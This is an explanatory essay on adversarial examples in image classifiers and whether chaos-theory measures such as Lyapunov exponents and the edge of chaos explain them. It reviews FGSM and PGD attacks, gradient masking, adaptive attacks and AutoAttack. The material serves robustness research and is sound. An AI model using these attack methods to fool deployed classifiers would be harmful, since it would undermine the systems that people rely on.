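# Do adversarial examples show that learned classifiers are chaotic?

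## What are adversarial examples, and what would it mean to call a classifier chaotic?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, two photographs look the same to a person, but an image classifier labels one correctly and the other as something unrelated. Christian Szegedy and his co-authors reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits them with the first observation. Chaos theory also studies small causes with large effects, and some researchers think the resemblance is more than superficial. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) uses ideas from chaos theory to explain and measure how easily an attacker can disturb a neural network. Whether such an explanation works depends on the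 definitions of "adversarial example" and "chaotic", which are both fairly exact.

### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and computes a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie for first place. The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. If an image gets 7.1 for "cat", 6.8 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 0.3.

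The margin is the gap between the two scores, but an attacker changes pixels, so the image's distance from the boundary also depends on how steeply that gap falls as the pixels change. The distance is roughly the margin divided by this slope in the steepest direction. Most of the argument about chaos concerns the slope.

A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change an attacker can make. The norm is the rule for measuring that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The usual L2 budget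 is 0.5, with the colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

These two budgets allow quite different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who uses that whole L2 budget on one colour value can shift it by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and ε are also given.

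Both norms are rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. The case for using them is strongest when ε is tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that digital images often store only 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. Yet they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest bit of the encoding.

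The damage a perturbation does depends on its direction as well as its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group, points to a comparison on handwritten digits in the paper by Szegedy and his co-authors. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while much larger random noise left it at 51%. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain that noise is less effective because its effects along any fixed direction cancel out on average, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes every pixel so that the effects add up. Many adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model fools another with a different architecture or different training data.

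### How attackers find them

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the direction in which to adjust them. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the attack as applying the same calculation to the image instead. The attack keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the image to increase the loss.

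The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and his co-authors. For an image x with loss L, it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

so each pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This is the best possible move if the loss is a straight slope across the whole budget. It usually isn't, and the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), allows for the curvature. It takes a smaller step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and goes on; whenever a step leaves the permitted region, a projection moves the image back to the nearest permitted point.

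Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation with the highest loss and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce that loss.

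PGD can fail badly, and when it does, a vulnerable model can look robust. One cause is the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying them all by a large constant changes no decisions, but it pushes the probability that the model assigns to its chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on the usual loss, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images. A broader set of attacks cut it to 40.22%. Another model kept 89.48% under the same gradient attack but 0% under one that used a different loss.

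This is gradient masking: apparent robustness that comes from uninformative gradients. Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- two improved versions of PGD, with different losses and automatic step sizes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. On 49 models from published defences, it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. It has since become the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to rank more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

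Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no change within the budget can cause an error. One of Croce and Hein's models for handwritten digits had 98.38% clean accuracy and, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, 93.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.32% certified accuracy. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within that budget must lie between the last two figures. For most models, no one has proved a lower bound on this share, so robust accuracy gives only an upper bound, which a new attack may lower.

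### Why the attack must fit the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Where a defence inserted a step with no usable derivative, they ran the model as normal but used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

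Two years later, most defences came with adaptive evaluations by their own inventors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen of these defences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below its claimed level. No single strategy worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is in slight tension with AutoAttack, which is automated, though Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimal test.

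One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the input switches many units on or off and the output changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues describe the result as a "chaotic partitioning" that destroys useful gradient information. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB, a gradient attack, found no adversarial examples against this model, and accuracy stayed at 79.28%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut it to 20.44%. A very erratic model can therefore look stable if it is tested only with a gradient attack, and that mistake is especially serious when asking whether classifiers are chaotic.

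Athalye and his co-authors list five warning signs of gradient masking, including a gradient-free attack that beats gradient attacks, a one-step attack that beats a repeated one, and an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it may change the input. Researchers began to take the absence of all five to mean that a defense does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list does not cover every case of masking, so a defense that shows none of the signs may still mask gradients.

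### What makes a system chaotic

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. Here, a system is called chaotic if it meets three conditions. First, the rule is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same future. Second, the states stay within a bounded region. Third, nearby states separate exponentially, at least while they are close together.

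The doubling map is about the simplest example. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part: x → 2x mod 1. Dropping the whole number joins 1 back to 0, so it makes sense to picture the states on a circle of circumference 1 and to measure gaps the short way round. Start from 0.37 and 0.38:

| Step | From 0.37 | From 0.38 | Gap around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
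| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The gap grows 32-fold in five steps. Exponential growth at rate λ multiplies a gap by e^(λt) after t steps, so λ = ln(32)/5 = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The growth cannot continue at the sixth step, because another doubling would give a gap of 0.64 and no two points on this circle are more than 0.5 apart. The actual gap is 0.36. From then on, we can infer almost nothing about how close the two numbers started from the distance between them.

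The definition needs the condition that states stay bounded. The rule x → 2x without the "mod 1" also doubles every gap, but its states run off towards infinity, and a small relative error at the start never grows. In a damped pendulum, gaps shrink and λ is negative, because the pendulum comes to rest in the same position wherever it started. Kent uses the same exponential formula for neural networks, with layers in place of time steps, and cautions that it is a shorthand with obvious limits.

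### Three ways to measure sensitivity

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It describes how very small changes to one particular input affect the outputs, so it can be large at one photograph and small at another.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A low value limits how sensitive the classifier can be anywhere, but because the constant measures the worst case, a high value may come from a region that contains no real images. Szegedy and his co-authors had suggested using it to study the instability they found. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* objects that the constant is a global property, not a local one, and so only weakly explains why small changes to ordinary images can easily change the classifier's output.

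The Lyapunov exponent, the λ of the doubling map, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate in the long run. All three measures agree for the doubling map because every step doubles every small gap, but they usually differ. Suppose a rule has slope 1/2 over most of its range and slope 10 on a short stretch, and a trajectory lands on the steep stretch one step in ten. The Lipschitz constant of a single step is 10. The Lyapunov exponent is 0.9 × ln(1/2) + 0.1 × ln(10), about −0.39, so nearby trajectories converge and the system is not chaotic. An attacker who gets one step, and an input on the steep stretch, could still make a small change ten times larger.

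A standard image classifier runs through its layers once and stops, so strictly there is no long run to average over. The usual substitute is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the same rate over a finite number of layers for one input. It comes from the Jacobian of those layers, so it applies only to small changes near that input.

### Four claims under one word

To say that learned classifiers are chaotic can mean any of the following:

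1. Layers amplify small differences exponentially.
2. This amplification causes adversarial examples.
3. Every learned model has it.
4. Nobody can remove it without losing accuracy.

None of these follows from the one before. If we add ten layers to a classifier, each of which doubles all the scores, differences grow 1,024-fold across the new layers, with an exponent of ln 2 per layer, as in the doubling map. The margins also grow 1,024-fold, so every decision stays the same and the model gains no new adversarial examples. Amplification does harm only where the amplified difference exceeds the margin. This can happen without many layers. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that linear behaviour is enough when the input has very many dimensions.

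The claim about every learned model is the easiest to refute, because one model that stayed robust under adaptive attacks would be a counterexample. Goodfellow and his co-authors observe that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist small perturbations. Ordinary training doesn't require them to learn such a function.

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly insensitive but useless, so the dispute is over how much accuracy a useful classifier must lose to become stable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers on a related question, whether more resources would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that gradient descent would keep leaving odd "squiggles" in what it learns, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly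 takes a bigger model and more data, and that with enough of both adversarial training would probably work. Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks need far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. That fits Christiano's guess, but it doesn't show what happens to accuracy once a network has enough capacity.

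## Do small input changes grow exponentially from layer to layer?

To check whether a network's layers amplify small differences, researchers can run it on an input and a slightly changed copy, then measure the gap between the two sets of internal values after each layer. Kent did this with trained image classifiers. Physicists and machine learning researchers had already worked out when such gaps grow in networks with random weights, and much of the talk of chaos in deep learning comes from that theory.

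### Layers as time steps

A simple network of L layers turns an input z₀ into a series of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, ending with the scores z_L, by the rule

z_l = φ(W_l z_{l−1} + b_l).

Here W_l is the layer's matrix of weights, b_l is a vector of constants called biases, and φ is the activation function, which is nonlinear and which the layer applies to each number separately. The vectors between input and output are called hidden states. In Kent's analogy, the hidden state is the state of the system and each layer is the rule for one time step.

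Suppose an attacker adds a small change δ₀ to the input. To a first approximation, each layer multiplies the difference it receives by its own Jacobian J_l, taken at the unperturbed hidden state. After L layers the difference is

δ_L ≈ J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁ δ₀.

Write J for the whole product, which is also the Jacobian of the network. The squared length of the output change is δ₀ᵀJᵀJδ₀. Among all input changes of a given length, the one that makes this largest points along the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. The square root of that eigenvalue is the largest singular value of J, written s_max, and it says how many times longer the most damaging small change becomes. Exponential growth at rate λ would multiply the change by e^(λL), so setting s_max = e^(λL) and solving gives the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE):

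λ = (1/L) ln s_max(J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁).

The FTLE is computed by multiplying the layers' Jacobians and then finding the largest stretch of the product. Multiplying each layer's largest stretch instead can overstate growth. For example, in a network with two layers and two numbers per layer, the first layer might double the first number and halve the second, and the second layer might do the reverse. Each layer's largest stretch is twofold, and multiplying these gives fourfold growth. But the product of the two Jacobians leaves every change as it was, so the FTLE is zero. Differences compound only if later layers keep stretching the directions that earlier layers stretched.

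A network also differs from the doubling map in ways that weaken the analogy. The doubling map applies the same rule at every step, whereas each layer has its own weights. Kent resolves this formally by adding the layer number to the state, so that one rule can be used for every layer, selecting the weights by layer number and then increasing that number by one. But because the number only increases, the system never returns to an earlier state. The hidden states also change dimension between layers. A photograph may enter as 150,528 numbers and leave as 101 scores, so comparing the length of a change in the input with its length in the output requires a choice of units.

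In a network of finite depth, calculating λ from the input and output alone assumes exponential growth instead of testing for it. Here λ is the logarithm of the total stretch divided by the number of layers, so it is positive whenever the total stretch is greater than 1, even if a single layer did all the stretching. Testing for exponential growth requires comparing the stretch at several depths.

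### Order and chaos in random networks

The theory of random networks makes predictions for every depth. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied untrained networks with very wide layers. They drew the weights and biases at random from normal distributions with mean zero. The variance was σ_w²/N for the weights, where N is the number of neurons in a layer, and σ_b² for the biases. With so many neurons, the average over a layer is almost the same in every random network, so the theory can replace it with its expected value. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation.

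It first gives the size of the signal. Let q_l be the mean square of the values that enter the activation function at layer l. Then

q_{l+1} = σ_w² E[φ(√q_l · z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. This is the variance map. For the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

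Next comes the growth of a small random change u. The layer's Jacobian has entries W_ij φ′(h_j), where h_j is the value entering neuron j's activation function and φ′ is its slope there. Squaring the new difference and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. What remains is the old squared length multiplied by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* · z)²].

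Each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference by χ, and therefore its length by √χ, which gives an exponent of ½ ln χ per layer. With χ = 1.1, a difference grows about elevenfold over 50 layers.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the representations of any two inputs grow more alike with depth until they become indistinguishable. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where the representations of nearby inputs separate. Larger weights stretch differences but also push more neurons onto the flat parts of the tanh curve, where φ′ is small. The two effects balance at χ = 1, the edge of chaos. With a bias variance of 0.09, a tanh network reaches this point at a weight variance of about 1.95.

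Poole and colleagues regarded the chaotic phase as an asset because it makes deep networks expressive. They passed a circle of inputs through random networks and found that large weights folded it into an increasingly tangled curve. The curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They also proved that shallow networks cannot compute such functions efficiently. They called the chaos transient because a network has a finite number of layers.

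χ describes what happens to a random change, though, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Consider a Jacobian with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.1. It stretches the worst direction tenfold but leaves the length of a random change almost the same on average. Over a very long run the gap closes, since nearly every random change has some component in the fastest-growing direction and that component eventually dominates. A network of 20 or 50 layers may stop well before then. Theorems about attacks on random networks deal with the worst direction, and they are a separate body of work.

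### Why networks start near the edge

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the squared gradient used in training is also multiplied by χ at each layer as it passes back through the network. At χ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.00003 of its original size over 100 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. At χ = 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold, and training becomes unstable.

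In the ordered phase, the similarity of two inputs approaches its final value over a characteristic depth ξ = −1/ln χ, which becomes infinite at the edge of chaos, where χ = 1. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with initial weight variances from 1 to 4. They found that networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ but could not explain the factor of six. By that rule, a network with χ = 0.9 can be trained with up to roughly 57 layers, and one with χ = 0.99 with nearly 600.

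These experiments tested whether a network could learn its training data at all. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was only 55%. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on the physics of the transition, cites studies in which starting at the edge did not by itself lead to good performance on new data. The 2016 theory also covered only fully connected networks with bounded activation functions, which left out the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the common activation function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. χ is easy to calculate for ReLU because the slope is 1 for half the neurons and 0 for the other half. This gives χ = σ_w²/2, so small differences keep their size when the weight variance is 2.

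Real networks have finite width, which makes the word "chaotic" ambiguous. At the edge of chaos calculated for infinite width, differences shrink in a typical finite network while their average over many networks grows. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, illustrates how the typical and average behavior can differ with an example in which each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The distance shrinks in most networks because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, but a few networks in which most of the factors happen to be 1.1 keep the mean constant. To preserve a typical difference, the weight variance must be higher than its value at the infinite-width edge, by about 8/N for tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05.

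That small correction compounds across layers. In simulated networks of width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its original value at the infinite-width edge and 0.83 at the corrected edge. Caesar argues that the typical network is the relevant one, because a practitioner trains a single network. Rare cases may also matter for security, since an attacker needs only one input on which a difference grows.

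### Do trained networks stay near the edge?

The results above are for untrained networks. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, asked whether the phase a network starts in still matters after training. They gave some neurons the tanh function and the rest Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Tanh makes signals shrink with depth and Swish makes them grow, so changing the share of Swish neurons moves the network between order and chaos. They calculated that the transition occurs at a Swish share of 32/35, or about 0.91, for very small inputs. In random 20-layer networks with larger inputs, they found it at about 0.83, where the measured Lyapunov exponent crossed zero.

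They then trained small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. On both, the networks classified new images most accurately with an intermediate mix, which was closer to the predicted point for digits than for clothing. This is suggestive but weak evidence that networks perform best at the edge of chaos. By Lesser and Chowdhury's own account, tuning the mix matters little in a network too shallow for deviations to build up, and these networks had only two hidden layers. The mix may help for some other reason, such as the variety of the neurons. The tests also used only unaltered images, so they didn't measure accuracy under attack.

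Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020) make a stronger claim in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, that trained networks perform best near the edge of chaos. But they define chaos differently. They build each network so that a late hidden layer has as many values as the input image, remove the layers after it, and repeatedly feed the output back in as input. They call the network chaotic if two nearby starting images remain apart after hundreds of rounds. Their threshold has the same form as χ = 1, but uses the Jacobian of the whole truncated network instead of one layer's.

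On Fashion-MNIST, a network with two hidden layers moved from order into chaos during training, and its loss on test images was lowest after the seventh pass through the data, close to the threshold between the two. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, followed a similar course on CIFAR-10 and performed best at the fifth pass. Some deeper networks approached the threshold from the chaotic side. One with 40 layers stayed in the chaotic phase until Feng and colleagues added two standard measures against overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of new data.

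In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), the same group studied a network with one hidden layer, which was simple enough for them to calculate its phase directly from its weights. The network started in the ordered phase and moved towards chaos as its weights grew. Its test loss was again lowest near the edge of chaos. The group also tried three strengths of a penalty on large weights, and the one that kept the network at the edge gave the highest test accuracy.

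These results support a link between the edge of chaos and accuracy, at least in small networks, but they are much weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that features learnt in the chaotic phase are unstable and therefore leave a model fragile under attack. However, their experiments measure accuracy and stability when the network is applied repeatedly, whereas in normal use an image goes through once, and they don't test attacks. Zhang and colleagues' network has a single hidden layer, so when they call it chaotic, they cannot mean that differences grow over many layers. They also stress that their measure depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, whereas the Jacobian from input to output varies from one image to the next. An attacker exploits the sensitivity that the Jacobian measures, and a network exactly at the edge of chaos could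 still be very sensitive to small changes in a particular photograph.

### What Kent measured

Kent's experiments are closer to the point, because he attacked trained classifiers and followed the difference through their layers in a single run. He used Food-101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes, and trained two kinds of network on it:

- five ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers whose names give the number of layers, from ResNet18 to ResNet152;
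- 24 custom convolutional networks, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 main layers and 32, 64, 128 or 256 channels per layer (the number of channels is a measure of width).

His attack is a five-step variant of PGD designed to change the scores as much as possible, rather than to cause a wrong answer. After each step it rescales the perturbation to a fixed size. He attacked only test images that every trained model had classified correctly.

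In one example, with 32 images and ResNet18, the adversarial change grew about 747-fold between input and output. Dividing ln(747) by 18 layers gives a growth rate of λ ≈ 0.368 per layer. Kent recorded the hidden states at seven points, and on a logarithmic plot the growth looked roughly exponential. For practical purposes he preferred total growth to the rate per layer. His susceptibility ratio is the size of the output change divided by the size of the adversarial input change. He summarises each model by the geometric mean of this ratio over many images and perturbation sizes. The ratio stayed fairly stable as he varied the perturbation size a thousandfold.

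If every ResNet layer multiplied differences by e^0.368, deeper ResNets would be far more sensitive. The table compares that prediction with the ratios he measured, and the last column shows the exponent per layer that each ratio implies.

| Network | Measured ratio | Ratio expected at λ = 0.368 | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 781 | 753 | 0.370 |
| ResNet34 | 791 | 270,000 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 | 854 | 98 million | 0.135 |
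| ResNet101 | 893 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | 847 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.044 |

ResNet152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet18 but amplifies the attack only 8% more. A constant growth rate per layer would overpredict ResNet152's amplification by a factor of more than 10²¹. ResNets group their layers into blocks, 8 in ResNet18 and 50 in ResNet152, and a constant rate per block would still predict that ResNet152 amplifies the attack by a factor of about 10¹⁸. Kent acknowledges that the exponential model is of limited use for these results.

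The custom networks let him vary the depth more cleanly. He measured them twice, first with random weights on inputs of random noise, then after training them on food photographs. Each range below covers the four widths.

| Main layers | Ratio, untrained | Ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.61–1.02 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.28–2.79 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7.12–15.5 | 2,361–2,846 |
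| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 |

The untrained networks come closest to exponential growth, but even their rate isn't constant. In the narrowest ones, the exponent per added layer falls from about 0.25 between 4 and 8 layers to 0.21 between 8 and 16, and 0.12 between 16 and 32. Between 32 and 64 layers, the ratio drops slightly. Kent calls this drop unexpected and doesn't explain it.

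After training, even the shallowest networks have ratios near 600, roughly a thousand times their untrained values. Going from 2 to 32 main layers multiplies the ratio by only about five, and in three of the four widths it falls at 64 layers. Kent describes this growth as closer to logarithmic than exponential. He still concludes that added depth raises vulnerability faster than it raises accuracy, which conflicts with some earlier comparisons of depth and width. His figures suggest that most of a trained network's sensitivity has little to do with compounding over many layers.

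### Why the growth levels off

Residual connections may explain why small changes grow slowly in ResNets. They add a block's input to its output, so the block computes z + f(z) instead of f(z) alone, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. If f responds only weakly to a small change, the block passes the change on almost unaltered. For example, if each block adds a contribution a fifth as long as the incoming change and at right angles to it, the change's length grows by about 2% per block, or 2.7-fold over 50 blocks.

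However, the trained custom networks also level off, and Kent built those as plain stacks of convolution, normalisation and ReLU, so residual connections cannot fully explain the levelling off.

Normalisation is another candidate. Kent works through a simplified network in which each layer is a d × d matrix of random numbers with variance 1. Multiplying by such a matrix makes a vector about √d times longer, and ReLU reduces the factor to √(d/2). Batch normalisation rescales the values in a layer by their spread across a batch of images, which cancels this factor. It stops the vectors from growing without limit, but two of them can still move apart relative to their size. That fits the untrained custom networks, which amplify attacks about a hundredfold at 32 layers despite having batch normalisation after every convolution.

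The remaining possible explanation is training. A classifier has to separate the scores of different foods enough to give confident answers, and the separation it needs may depend more on the task than on the number of layers. A deeper network would then spread roughly the same total amplification over more layers. The ResNets' implied exponents are consistent with this, since they fall almost in inverse proportion to depth. Kent's tables alone can't confirm the idea, because his untrained networks received noise while his trained ones received photographs. Running both kinds of network on the same photographs would separate the effect of training from the effect of the inputs.

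There are two less interesting explanations. The output difference may have hit a ceiling, as the gap between two points does in the doubling map. If so, a perturbation ten times larger would produce the same output change, and the ratio would fall to a tenth. But the ratio stayed stable over a thousandfold range of sizes, which counts against this. Or the five-step attack may have missed the worst direction, perhaps by more in deep networks than in shallow ones. The measured ratio is only a lower limit on the true stretch, so deep ResNets could well be more sensitive than the table suggests, but it would be surprising if the attack had missed a factor of 10²¹.

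### How the units inflate the ratio

The figure of 747 also depends on an unusual measure of length. To compare vectors of different dimensions, Kent uses the root mean square of a vector's entries, which is the ordinary L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of entries.

When a network has many more inputs than outputs, this makes the input change look small compared with the output change. With n inputs and m outputs, the ratio is √(n/m) times larger than in the L2 norm. Kent doesn't give the size of his images. If they had the usual ResNet format of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, n is 150,528. With 101 outputs, the ratio is inflated about 39-fold, and 747 becomes about 19 in the L2 norm. Kent gives the number of outputs only for the custom networks. If the ResNets kept their standard 1,000 outputs, 747 would become about 61.

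The root mean square is a legitimate choice, since people do notice changes pixel by pixel. A ratio of 747 means that a typical pixel change of 0.0001 produces a typical score change of 0.075. But the conversion factor comes from the network's input and output sizes, not from any dynamics across its layers. Assuming 224-pixel images and 101 outputs, it accounts for more than half of ln(747), and removing it lowers λ for ResNet18 from 0.368 to about 0.16. If the noise inputs had the same format, every untrained custom network with 16 or fewer main layers would shrink the attack in the L2 norm. Comparisons between networks with the same input and output sizes are unaffected, so neither the levelling off with depth nor the large jump with training is an artefact of the units.

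### From sensitivity to mistakes

A large change in a classifier's scores matters only if it changes the answer, so Kent compared each model's susceptibility ratio with its accuracy under attack. At a perturbation size of 0.01, in his units, the correlation was −0.911, meaning that models with higher ratios tended to keep less of their accuracy. The link also held to some extent across designs. The custom network with 2 main layers and 32 channels has a ratio of 579, not far below those of the ResNets, and its accuracy fell much as theirs did as attack size increased. Among the ResNets, whose ratios are close together, higher ratios corresponded only slightly to lower accuracy under attack.

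This is the best evidence in the paper that the ratio measures something relevant to adversarial examples. But the figure comes from a single perturbation size, and the attack was not designed to cause errors, so a stronger one could lower the accuracies and perhaps reorder the models. Kent leaves adversarially trained networks for future work. A correlation across models also cannot show that growth from layer to layer causes the errors. The ratio measures only the total change from input to output, so a shallow network with steep slopes would fit the same line.

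He also estimates how large a perturbation an image can withstand by dividing the distance from the network's scores to the nearest tie by the susceptibility ratio. Suppose a model gives five classes the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The first two classes tie when both score 1.35, which is a distance of about 0.47 in his units. With a ratio of 25, the estimate is 0.019. He presents this as a quick approximation to a certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can change the answer, but warns that it will be a substantial overestimate. The ratio is a geometric mean, and a guarantee would need the largest stretch near the image.

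In another of Kent's examples, two-class models face attacks of equal size. One model's probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, while a second model's move from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. The first model's output changed three times as much, but only the second model's answer changed, because its margin was small. Kent uses this example to criticize certified radii, which rank the first model as more robust. It is also a reason not to predict mistakes from amplification alone.

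## Do Lyapunov exponents show where a classifier can be fooled?

Kent's susceptibility ratio averages over many images to describe a whole network. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures sensitivity at one input, so researchers can compute it at thousands of inputs and map where a classifier is sensitive. These maps don't reliably show where it can be fooled. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, found the highest exponents along the decision boundaries. Later work has shown that the highest exponents can also lie elsewhere, and the exponent at an image is a poor guide to its distance from the boundary.

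### Ridges along the decision boundary

Storm and colleagues began with a toy problem, classifying 40,000 points in a plane by whether they lay inside or outside a circle. They trained fully connected tanh networks of various depths and widths on 90% of the points, and every network reached at least 98% accuracy. They then calculated the Lyapunov exponents from the input to the last hidden layer.

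In the deep, narrow networks, the exponents formed a ridge of large positive values along the circle. The direction of greatest stretch was perpendicular to this ridge. Physicists use similar ridges in moving fluids, called Lagrangian coherent structures, to divide a complicated flow into regions.

Storm and colleagues describe the two sides of the ridge as basins of attraction, one for each class. Similarly, when a ball is released at the crest between two valleys, a tiny push decides which valley it ends up in, but further down the same push makes no difference. The ball's motion isn't chaotic, even though it is sensitive to its starting point near the crest. A ridge of high exponents is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is chaotic, since any system that sorts its inputs into two groups can have one.

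The height of the ridge also fits poorly with steady exponential growth. On the boundary, the total stretch over all L hidden layers, e^(λL), levelled off as Storm and colleagues made the networks deeper. In their explanation, training teaches the network to give neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle outputs that differ by about 1. If those points are 0.01 apart, the network needs a total stretch of roughly 100, which gives an exponent of 1.15 per layer with 4 layers but only 0.115 with 40. In their 2023 preprint, they add that the total is larger when the points are more densely packed.

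This supports the idea that the task, not the depth, set the total amplification in Kent's ResNets, but only indirectly, because the toy networks are far simpler than a ResNet.

At the centre of the plane, away from the boundary, the total stretch was roughly N·e^(−CL), where N is the number of neurons per layer, L is the depth and C is a positive constant. Small differences there therefore shrink exponentially with depth. Deeper networks have sharper ridges mainly because the stretch on either side of the ridge decreases, while the stretch along the ridge stays about the same.

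Width has the opposite effect. The stretch at the centre grows in proportion to N until it matches the stretch on the boundary, and the ridge disappears. The width at which this happens grows exponentially with depth. Storm and colleagues suggest that very wide networks classify differently, with the hidden layers scattering the inputs across a space with so many dimensions that the output layer can separate them. To test this, they left the hidden weights random and trained only the output layer. The error fell as the network became wider, although it stayed above that of a fully trained network.

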